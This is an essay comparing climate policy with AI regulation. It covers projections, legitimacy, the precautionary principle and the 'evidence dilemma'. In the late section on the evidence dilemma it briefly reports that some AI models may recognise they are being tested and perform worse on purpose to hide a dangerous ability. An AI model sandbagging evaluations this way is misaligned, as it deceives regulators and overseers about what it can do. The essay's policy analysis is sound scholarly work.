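# Rules Based on Projected Harm: What Climate Governance Shows for AI Regulation

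## Why some rules have to rest on projections

Most rules on safety and pollution follow harm that somebody has already measured. People fall ill or get hurt, investigators trace the cause, and a legislature or an agency sets a limit. A smaller group of rules restricts an activity because models indicate that it will do harm later. Climate policy is the largest example and has worked this way since the late 1980s. Rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer example, because part of the case for them concerns what future systems may be able to do.

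For carbon dioxide, the main reason not to wait is that the gas accumulates. It stays in the atmosphere for many decades to centuries, so each year's emissions add to the stock from earlier years. The 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, projected that if global emissions stayed near their 1994 level, the concentration of carbon dioxide would keep rising for at least two centuries. It would reach about 500 parts per million by 2100, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

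The level at which the carbon dioxide concentration settles depends mostly on total emissions, and much less on their timing. The IPCC calculated that humanity could emit roughly 630 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100 if the concentration was to settle at 450 parts per million. Even the lowest of its six emission paths came to 770 billion. Higher emissions in the early decades therefore require lower ones later to reach the same level, and a government that waits for proof uses up part of a limited allowance. Sulphate aerosols, fine particles that also come from burning fossil fuels, leave the air quickly, and their effect on the climate adjusts soon after emissions change. A regulator dealing only with aerosols could therefore wait to confirm the harm before cutting emissions.

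Warming also lags behind the gases that cause it because the oceans take up heat slowly, so the warming measured on any date is less than the warming that would follow if concentrations stayed constant. The IPCC estimated in 1995 that only 50 to 90 percent of the eventual warming would have occurred by 2100, even if concentrations stopped rising at that point. The equipment that produces the emissions also lasts for decades. A coal-fired power station that a government approves today may still be running in the 2060s. The IPCC uses the term "lock-in" for the way past investments, technologies and habits constrain what a society can do next.

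### From emissions to damage

Several steps lie between a tonne of carbon dioxide and a ruined harvest, and a different kind of uncertainty enters at each.

A warming projection starts with future emissions, which depend on human choices about population, economic growth, land use, technology and fuel. Measuring the atmosphere cannot settle these choices in advance. In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that warming would reach 2.6°C above the pre-industrial level in 2100 if countries do everything they have promised. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that this was about 0.1°C higher than UNEP's estimate a year earlier. UNEP attributed the increase to the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, and to revised figures for historical emissions. The first was one government's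 decision, and neither concerns how the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

How much emissions raise concentrations depends on the carbon cycle. Oceans, soils and forests absorb part of what people emit, and models differ on how much these sinks will absorb in future. Rapid warming could also kill forests and release their carbon. In 1995 the IPCC estimated that this could release between zero and 200 billion tonnes over one to two centuries. The upper end is nearly a third of the 630 billion tonne allowance above.

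Concentrations then change the temperature. Extra greenhouse gas alters the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, and the planet warms until the two match again. The central quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1990 the IPCC put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. A textbook approximation joins it to the concentration:

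eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

Here S is the climate sensitivity and C is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million. For 500 parts per million the logarithm is about 0.84, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is between roughly 1.3°C and 3.8°C. That threefold spread would remain even if future emissions were known exactly.

Part of the spread arises because models represent clouds, oceans, sea ice and vegetation differently. The World Climate Research Programme runs the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to compare them. Modelling groups run their models on shared inputs, so that differences between the results reflect the models and not the inputs, and the project archives the results. To estimate natural variability, researchers run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The scatter indicates how much the climate varies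 by itself, as it does in an El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun add natural variation from outside the climate system. The IPCC (2024) notes in its glossary that all of these comparisons can miss systematic errors, which researchers have to look for by checking simulations against observations.

Impacts are even harder to project, because they depend on local conditions and regional projections are less reliable than global ones. In 1995, models that included only greenhouse gases generally projected more rain in the Asian summer monsoon, while models that also included some of the effects of aerosols suggested that monsoon rain might decrease. A farmer or dam-builder in India could not tell from these models whether to expect more rain or less. Impacts also depend on more than the weather, since the same heatwave kills more people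 in a city without cooling. The IPCC treats risk as the result of an interaction between a hazard (the heatwave or flood), exposure (who and what is in its way) and vulnerability (how badly it can hurt them).

The final step converts impacts into damages, usually expressed in money. Economists do this with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. They have to choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a loss counts the later it occurs, and the IPCC's glossary describes that choice as a judgement based on values. Projected damages therefore depend on human choices about how much to emit and how much weight to give the people who bear the result.

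A single projected range can combine uncertainty about emissions with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to them. In 1995 the IPCC projected warming of about 1°C to 3.5°C between 1990 and 2100. The low figure combined its lowest emission path with a low climate sensitivity, and the high figure combined its highest path with a high sensitivity. A legislature can change emissions but not climate sensitivity, and the range alone does not show how much of the spread comes from each.

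### Projection, forecast, prediction, scenario

Four words for statements about the future recur in climate law and in AI policy, and people often use them interchangeably.

A *projection* is a model's estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held. For example, UNEP's 2026 report projects that warming will reach 2.8°C by 2100 if the world stays on its current path. This is not a prediction that the world will stay on that path.

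A *forecast* is an unconditional statement of what is expected to happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a 70 percent chance of El Niño conditions by December. Climate forecasts start from the present state of the oceans and atmosphere and usually reach from a season to a decade ahead.

*Prediction* has the least settled meaning of the four terms. The IPCC's glossary treats "climate prediction" and "climate forecast" as synonyms and adds that such statements are usually probabilistic. Elsewhere the word implies more certainty. *No uncertain terms*, a letter in Physics Today, gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. The two usages are compatible if an eclipse prediction counts as a forecast with a probability close to one.

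A *scenario* is a plausible and internally consistent description of one possible future. The IPCC says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". One example is IS92a, the middle scenario of the six in the 1995 report. It is a set of assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and energy supply up to 2100.

Modellers put a scenario into a model and get a projection out. The projection becomes a forecast only when someone adds that it is the most likely outcome, as the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* states explicitly. People, including specialists, easily take that extra step. When Bray and von Storch (2009) surveyed climate scientists for *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 29 percent associated projections with probable developments, and about 20 percent associated predictions with merely possible ones. This difference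 matters for rules because a forecast that does not come true was wrong or unlucky, while a projection can miss either because the model was bad or because people changed course, which is often the purpose of the rule.

### A treaty before detection

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. In December of that year, the UN General Assembly endorsed the panel and gave it a first task that, according to the IPCC, included elements for a possible future convention on climate. Governments were therefore already considering a treaty before the panel's first report came out in 1990. According to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), the General Assembly took note of the report's findings and decided that same year to open negotiations.

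The 1990 report left open whether human emissions had yet changed the climate. Several research groups had claimed a statistically significant warming trend over the previous hundred years. But the IPCC would not claim detection unless the observed changes also agreed with detailed model predictions of the greenhouse effect, so that scientists could say they understood the cause.

Negotiators did not wait for that. More than 140 states took part, and they finished in under seventeen months, according to *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a history from the UN's library of international law. The convention opened for signature in June 1992 and entered into force on 21 March 1994. Its objective, in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with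 the climate system". The drafters chose to target concentrations, which come between emissions and harm and which instruments could already measure, but they left "dangerous" undefined. In the preamble, they conceded "many uncertainties in predictions of climate change", especially about its timing, size and regional pattern.

The IPCC did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Researchers had made progress partly by adding sulphate aerosols to their models, which represented human effects on the atmosphere more realistically. Instead of relying on the global average alone, they had also compared the pattern of warming across regions, seasons and heights in the atmosphere with the pattern that models produced. The match grew stronger over time, and the vertical pattern did not fit the sun or volcanoes as a cause.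 Even so, the IPCC wrote that the signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability".

The sequence shows only that projections were enough to start a regime. Before detection, governments accepted a framework with an objective, a process and a duty to keep talking. Binding emission targets for industrialised countries came with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, after the 1995 report had provided the first evidence of cause. Early agreement also did not make the regime secure. The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the IPCC's member governments have failed six times in a row to agree a timeline for its next reports.

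### The corresponding chain for AI

An AI developer trains a system using computing power, data and methods, which determine its capability, meaning what it can do. Capability causes harm only through misuse, when a person uses the system to cause harm, or malfunction, when the system does damage that neither its developer nor its user intended. The amount of harm again depends on exposure and vulnerability. For example, a system that finds flaws in software is more dangerous to a hospital that never updates its computers than to one that does.

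Human choices enter this chain at least twice, when companies decide how much to spend on training and when they decide what to release and to whom. The analogy is weakest in the middle of the chain. Climate modellers can rely on the physics of heat and on a carbon budget that must balance. Nobody knows of an equivalent of climate sensitivity that converts computing power into a list of dangerous abilities, and a better method can raise capability without extra computing power. Natural variability has a rough counterpart in the crime, fraud and error that existed before AI. Attributing a rise in cyberattacks to AI requires knowing how many there would have been without it.

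The reasons for acting early also differ. Carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet long after a power station has closed, whereas an AI system generally stops acting when its operator switches it off. The important exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since nobody can recall the copies. Lock-in is a closer parallel between the two fields. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI, meaning that the risks are hard to foresee until the technology is in use at scale, and by then it is hard to regulate. It adds the "pacing problem", which is that laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. The argument for early AI rules therefore rests on entrenchment and speed, and much less on physical build-up. Climate change gave scientists decades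 to check the early links of the chain before the worst effects were due. A new AI capability may be in wide use within months, which makes waiting riskier but also leaves less time to test the projection.

Regulators in both fields had some evidence to work from, so "before harms appear" is a matter of degree. By 1995 the world had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C since the late nineteenth century, and the sea had risen by 10 to 25 centimetres in a hundred years, though it had been unclear how much of this people had caused. Some harms from AI are also already visible. In a 2024 survey of European specialists by Ojanen and colleagues, 55 percent of respondents picked concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46 percent picked disinformation and 41 percent picked algorithmic discrimination. At least half expected significant risks to society within two decades, and 18 percent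 expected extreme ones. The panel was small, with 22 answers in that round and only two from industry, and it answered before much of the recent growth in AI capability. Still, its members were worried largely about problems that had already begun. A rule against biased hiring software can draw on actual cases, but a rule meant to stop an AI system from helping someone make a biological weapon has to rest on a projection, because the first case could be catastrophic.

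## What makes a rule about future harm legitimate

A fuel tax based on a climate projection costs drivers money now. The benefit comes decades later, mostly to other people, and the drivers will never be able to check whether it came. People use the word "legitimacy" both for whether drivers ought to accept such a tax and for whether they do, which are separate questions.

### Acceptance and justification

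In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that people may believe in an order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality. He thought such belief made an order more stable than self-interest or habit could. Polls and protests give some measure of this belief.

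In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate only if it has a right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed testing this by whether people comply better with the reasons they already have when they follow the authority's directives than when they rely on their own judgement. Most drivers have some reason not to worsen floods in 2080, but no driver can work out alone how much to limit their fuel use. A government with a sound projection can do better. The quality of the projection is therefore part of the case for the rule under Raz's test, because drivers might do better to ignore a fuel tax based on a badly wrong projection.

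A policy can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since voters may support a coal subsidy that has little to justify it. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. In this sense, a rule about future harm is legitimate if the people bound by it have reasons they could recognise for accepting it, even when it disadvantages them. Their actual acceptance is evidence that they have such reasons, but does not prove it.

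### Input, process and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, chiefly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from laws that solve problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third part, "throughput", which is the quality of the process between input and output. She judges it by whether decision-making is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

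A rule against a harm that people can already observe can draw much of its legitimacy from output, meaning its results. After governments took lead out of petrol, for example, doctors could measure less lead in children's blood. The benefit of a climate rule is harder to show because it is the difference between the actual world and a world without the rule, which nobody will ever observe. Input is also weaker, because many of the people with most to gain are not yet born and cannot vote or consent, while the miners and commuters who bear the costs are alive, know they bear them, and vote. Climate rules therefore have to rely more on process, since a commuter who cannot see the result can still see who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether anyone answered the objections.

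A careful process cannot make a rule legitimate on its own. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argued that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that even an excellent process can make up for neither. A bad process, however, damages both. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured its achievements, including its work on enlarging the EU. Schmidt still considers process indispensable where voters are far from the decision and results "may be uncertain for some time", as in climate policy. A careful process can help a rule stay legitimate while people wait for results, provided they also had a say and can see some nearer benefit, such as cleaner air.

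The standards for a good process can also conflict with one another. Wide consultation, for example, slows decisions. Transparency creates a sharper conflict for AI, because a regulator who publishes every detail of a test for dangerous biological knowledge may help somebody acquire that knowledge.

### When officials use scientific advice

The science behind a rule also needs a fair process. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) asked why so much scientific advice goes unused. They drew on research into American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice has to be credible to its users, relevant to a choice they face, and produced fairly. They called this fairness "legitimacy", a narrower use of the word because it applies to the advice rather than the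 rule. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the group's 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies and named the same three criteria.

Advice has to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance. Its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its experts asked. The IPCC's founders concentrated on credibility, using peer review and strict vetting of participants, but members from developing countries soon objected that the panel had too few of their scientists and perspectives. Improving advice on one criterion can also weaken it on another. When officials help frame the questions, a report becomes more relevant, but it can also look as if politics has biased the science.

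Most people cannot evaluate a climate model, so they judge it by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. A seasonal El Niño forecast can be checked within a year, whereas a projection for 2100 depends for much longer on trust in the people and procedures behind it. Many forecasts of AI capabilities are closer to the El Niño case because they can be checked within a few years. AI forecasters can therefore gain or lose a reputation for accuracy faster than climate modellers could.

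A weakness of the case studies is that all three criteria depend on how people perceive a report, so a researcher who already knows that officials ignored a report can usually find a criterion it failed to meet.

### Does agreed science lead to agreed policy?

The history of the climate treaty poorly fits the common view that governments will agree on what to do once scientists agree on the facts. Governments signed the 1992 convention before the IPCC had detected a human influence on the climate, and the United States left the Paris Agreement when the evidence was far stronger. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2010) calls this view the linear model and thinks it is harmful.

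In his best-known illustration, described in an American Scientist review of his book, Pielke asks the reader to imagine being in an auditorium with fifty other people. If someone shouts that a tornado is coming, the group has to decide whether to go down to the basement. Everybody wants to survive, so information about the tornado nearly settles the matter. If the same group has to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of information will settle it, because they disagree about values. Pielke calls scientists who treat the second kind of question like the first "stealth issue advocates". They present a political preference as a scientific finding, and the public learns to discount both.

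In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) went further and argued that more research can deepen a dispute, because nature is complex enough for each side to find respectable facts that support it. An economist and an ecologist may both be right about a dam and still recommend opposite things. Sarewitz concluded that environmental controversies exist only because values and interests conflict, and that politicians should argue about those openly. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in Slate, noted that the American climate dispute was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the research caused the bitterness, and the article also pointed to partisanship in Congress, the failed Copenhagen summit and errors in the IPCC's 2007 report.

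Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology whose work Cash and colleagues build on, argues that experts and officials negotiate the border between science and policy. The climate convention, for example, does not define "dangerous", so someone has to decide whether a temperature limit is a scientific finding or a political choice, and that decision determines who may take part in the argument. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that scientific debates often admit only credentialed experts, which makes them a poor place to settle what a society values.

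These objections are convincing against the claim that science can choose a policy, but weaker against the claim that shared facts narrow a dispute. Pielke himself accepts that science can be decisive where options are few and people broadly share values, as *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis notes. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), observe that climate negotiators seldom reopen the IPCC's official summaries, which their own governments have approved. This lets negotiators spend their time on who should cut emissions and who should pay. Buck and colleagues also warn against narrowing disputes too far, because open struggle over policy alternatives is part of what makes a democratic decision legitimate.

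AI has disputes of both kinds. Almost nobody wants an AI system to help a terrorist make a pathogen, so that case resembles the tornado, except that people disagree about how close the danger is. The dispute over whether a few companies should control the most capable systems is closer to the abortion case. Arguments about when AI will reach some capability can easily become a proxy for this second dispute, which a better forecast would not resolve.

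### The French fuel tax

France's carbon tax on fuel rose in steps under a schedule that parliament had approved, and the next increase was due in January 2019. On 17 November 2018, protesters in yellow safety vests began blocking roads and roundabouts across the country. The government cancelled the increase that December.

An elected parliament had lawfully passed the tax, and most of the protesters' complaints had little to do with climate science. They objected that people in small towns, who had to drive to work, were paying while the government had just cut taxes on wealth. Most of the revenue went into the general budget, so households got little of it back.

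A later survey fits this reading. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) found that at least three quarters of French respondents considered climate change an important problem, and only around 12 percent denied it. But France was the most pessimistic of the 20 countries surveyed about whether climate policies would work. Only around 40 percent of French respondents thought a carbon tax would encourage people to drive less, compared with more than 55 percent in Japan, Poland, South Korea and Spain. The survey ran in 2021 and 2022, so the revolt may have shaped these answers.

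Whether a carbon tax hurts a household depends on what happens to the money. Suppose the government returns all of it in equal payments. Ignoring changes in behaviour and administrative costs, each person's yearly gain is then:

net gain = t × (average emissions − own emissions)

Here t is the tax per tonne. At $45 a tonne, the carbon price in the survey's example, someone who emits two tonnes less than the average gains $90 a year. Poorer people usually emit less, so most of them gain. A poor commuter with a long drive and no bus may still lose money, and France made no equal payment to offset the cost.

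### What moves support for climate policy

The survey covered 40,680 people in countries that produce 72 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Its samples were fairly representative in high-income countries, but in middle-income countries they over-represented educated city-dwellers with internet access, even after reweighting. In the high-income countries, 58 percent of respondents supported a green infrastructure programme, 43 percent supported a ban on combustion-engine cars and 37 percent supported a carbon tax with cash transfers.

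Dechezleprêtre and colleagues then examined which beliefs were associated with support for these three policies. The table shows the share of the variation in support that each belief accounted for.

| Belief | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| Low-income earners would lose | 8.3% |
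| Worry about the consequences of climate change | 4.2% |
| Knowledge that climate change is real and human-caused | 2.0% |
| Trust in the government | 1.6% |

Trust in government mattered surprisingly little, which is some evidence against the idea that good process alone will win people over. But trust is only a rough measure of the quality of a process. These findings are also correlations, and some people may believe a tax does not work because they already dislike it.

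The researchers therefore randomly assigned respondents to watch a short video about the effects of climate change in their own country, a five-minute video about how the three policies work and who gains or loses, both videos, or neither. The climate video made people more willing to sign a petition and donate money, but it barely changed their support for the policies. The policy video raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, on average by 27 percent of its starting level. A rise of that size would take support from 37 percent, for example, to about 47 percent. Watching both videos raised support by 33 percent of its starting level. Among those who saw only the policy video, the share who thought low earners would gain from the tax rose from 30 percent to 47 percent.

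Respondents answered shortly after watching and heard no opposing campaign, so the effect might be smaller in real politics. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Mildenberger and others (2022) of Canada and Switzerland, which already paid carbon rebates. Telling people how much they received had very little effect in Switzerland and reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Explaining a policy seems to help most before people treat their position on it as a sign of party loyalty.

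### What public concern about AI can justify

Opinion polls in 2026 found widespread public concern about AI. This concern gives legislators good reason to put AI on the agenda, pay for independent assessment and ask companies what they know. A government that ignored it would need to explain why.

Public concern about AI does not show support for any particular rule. In the climate survey, large majorities in every country wanted action, but just over a third of people in rich countries supported the carbon tax. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous has not said whether they support a limit on training compute or a delay before release, or what they would give up for either. Pollsters would learn more by describing a specific rule, stating its likely downsides and asking whether people expect it to work.

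Public concern is also poor evidence about which harms will occur. Most respondents to the climate survey correctly expected worse droughts and heatwaves, but most also expected more volcanic eruptions, which climate scientists do not expect. A regulator can use a poll to learn how much risk people are willing to bear, but still needs a forecast to estimate how large the risk is.

AI rules would also burden different people than a fuel tax does. A testing requirement for the most capable models would first affect a handful of wealthy companies, so the opposition is unlikely to resemble a commuter revolt. Those companies can lobby more effectively than commuters can, and they can pass some of the burden on to users through higher prices or later access to useful systems. If a dangerous capability is only a few years away, most of the people an AI rule protects are already alive and can vote,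 which gives the rule a stronger claim to input legitimacy than a rule for the climate of 2100.

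## The argument for acting before the evidence is complete

A government with a projection of serious harm has to decide whether to restrict the activity now or wait until it knows more. The case for acting now has four premises:

1. The harm would be grave.
2. Waiting would remove options for preventing it.
3. The projection meets some standard of evidence.
4. The measure is proportionate to the danger.

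If all four are true, the government should act even though it cannot yet prove that the harm will occur.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers call this argument the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992 at the same summit where they opened the climate convention for signature. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States must apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

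Article 3(3) of the climate convention (UNFCCC) is worded similarly to the Rio text. It says governments "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change, and that uncertainty "should not be used as a reason for postponing such measures". The Rio text has the firmer "shall not", but it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, whereas the convention also calls for action. The convention adds that policies should secure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". Neither text specifies how far the evidence may fall short of full certainty.

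These are examples of weak precaution, which holds that uncertainty alone does not justify delay. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is too remote. Canada wrote the Rio definition into its main environmental protection act, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca.

Strong precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, describes a version for AI in which officials would ask what evidence of benefit justifies spreading the technology. The choice between strong and weak precaution matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because only weak precaution then lets the activity continue.

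Some AI companies have used a standard close to the strong one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger, but the measure was mild, since they still released the models.

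### Regulation has risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that people who invoke precaution usually count the harm on only one side. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. Strong precaution would forbid both the nuclear plant and the ban, so Sunstein concludes that it gives no guidance.

In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, according to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Together with an existing network for follow-up care, the screening saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. If a broad rule had delayed such tools, some of those people would have lost their sight. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* about self-driving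 cars, which people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Sunstein's objection rules out strong precaution as a general rule but not weak precaution, because a government can weigh a measure's own risks when deciding whether to adopt it. The objection is also weaker against narrow rules, such as a requirement to test the largest general-purpose models for knowledge of biological weapons, which would not affect an eye-screening tool. The harms of acting and of waiting may also differ in kind, since a delayed medicine can still arrive but a society may never recover from a catastrophe. Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic risks.

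However, the severity of a possible harm is not enough on its own to justify a rule. If someone treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs the drawbacks of any rule, and any sufficiently frightening story would justify any restriction.

### The value of waiting

A government that waits may learn that the danger is not real and avoid the cost of the measure. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and an example shows when it is large enough to justify delay.

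Suppose a measure costs C whenever the government adopts it, and adopting it now would prevent the harm completely. The harm has a probability p and would cause a loss L. If the government waits, it finds out whether the harm is real and pays for the measure only if it is. By then, though, it can avoid only a share r of the loss. The expected costs are:

acting now: C

waiting: p × [C + (1 − r)L]

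Acting now is therefore cheaper when:

C(1 − p) < p(1 − r)L

The left side is the money the government can expect to waste on a danger that turns out not to exist, and the right side is the damage it can expect to suffer from waiting.

Suppose a measure costs $5 billion, the harm it addresses would cause a $100 billion loss, and there is a 10 percent chance that the harm is real. Whether acting early is worth the cost depends on how much of the loss a late response could still avoid.

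| Share of the loss still avoidable after waiting (r) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice | Probability of harm above which acting now wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5bn | $1.5bn | Waiting | 33% |
| 0.55 | $5bn | $5bn | Equal | 10% |
| 0.2 | $5bn | $8.5bn | Acting now | 6% |

A government would miss this if it compared acting now only with never acting and left out the option of acting later. Never acting has an expected cost of $10 billion, twice the price of the measure, so acting now would look right in every row.

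For sulphate aerosols r stays close to 1, while for carbon dioxide it falls with every year of emissions.

Waiting is valuable only if the government learns something in time to act on it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the evidence arrives too late to prevent any of the damage. In the top row of the table, the expected cost of waiting then rises from $1.5 billion to $5.75 billion, and acting now becomes the better choice, even though a timely warning would let the government avoid 90 percent of the damage.

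### How likely does the harm have to be?

The minimum probability that justifies acting now, shown in the last column of the table, ranges from 6 to 33 percent for the same measure and the same loss, so no single standard of evidence suits every rule. Courts have their own tests of how strong a government's evidence of danger must be. A model's record on earlier projections helps show how far to trust it.

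A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a danger exceeds it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for the question of whether AI systems can suffer. The version of the precautionary principle it examines calls for relatively undemanding protections once the probability that a system can suffer passes a threshold. But experts cannot confidently apply this principle when they are unsure whether a system passes the threshold.

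How much this matters depends on where the estimates fall. Suppose experts put the chance of harm anywhere between 1 and 30 percent. If a late response could avoid 90 percent of the loss, all of them should favour waiting, because their estimates are below the threshold of 33 percent. If it could avoid only 20 percent, the threshold is 6 percent, and experts with estimates on either side of it should reach different conclusions. A regulator can therefore sometimes decide whether to wait even when the probabilities are very uncertain, provided it has a reasonable idea of how much of the loss a late response could avoid. But for a technology that does not yet exist, estimates of r can be as speculative as estimates of p.

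### Technologies and rules both become entrenched

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that regulators understand a technology best when it is hardest to change. In the worked example, the government's estimate of p improves as r falls.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the history of the early internet that governments should consider safety early, while designers can still build it in. Engineers' initial technical decisions about the internet persisted even as new risks emerged.

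Rules can become entrenched as well. Companies hire compliance staff, regulators organise their work around the existing law, and firms that can afford to comply may want to keep it because it burdens smaller rivals. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, expects the law to be difficult to amend and warns that it may commit institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops. CFG wants broader and more adaptable regulation, so its criticism is about how early rules are designed and gives little support to having no rules.

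Reversible measures are easier to justify. Suppose a late response could avoid 70 percent of the loss in the worked example. Waiting would then cost $3.5 billion in expectation, less than the $5 billion measure. But if the government could recover half the cost of the measure after learning that the danger was false, the expected cost of acting now would fall to $2.75 billion. Collingridge similarly advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply. A temporary delay before a model's release fits that advice better than a permanent ban, though a company that loses its lead during the delay may never recover it.

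### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2025 edition, early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described the danger of acting early as "entrenching ineffective interventions". The newer wording is better because a useless rule does much less damage if a government can repeal it the next year than if it stays in force for decades.

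In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* restated the dilemma for the UN's member states. Policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This version leaves out the downsides of acting too soon, so it becomes an argument for acting quickly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew that conclusion in a United Nations press release (2026), telling leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising".

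There is good evidence that AI advances faster than legislation. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months, less than half the time the EU took to pass its AI Act. Test scores do not measure harm, but with progress this fast, the models a legislature studies at the start of a debate may be obsolete by the end.

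Regulators may also learn less by waiting on AI than they did by waiting on climate change. Scientists could measure temperatures independently of oil companies, and the evidence of human influence grew clearer as warming continued. With AI, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains, developers largely design the safety tests and choose which results to share with governments. Models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, so those tests no longer show which models are more capable. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform worse on purpose, hiding a dangerous ability. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

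### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, writing that the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took the more qualified position that if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy", there should be strong evidence of the risks behind it.

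Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily find and remove openly hostile statements about a group from a language model's output, for example, but subtler bias in its associations remains. Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each launch would still complete nine safely about 39 percent of the time.

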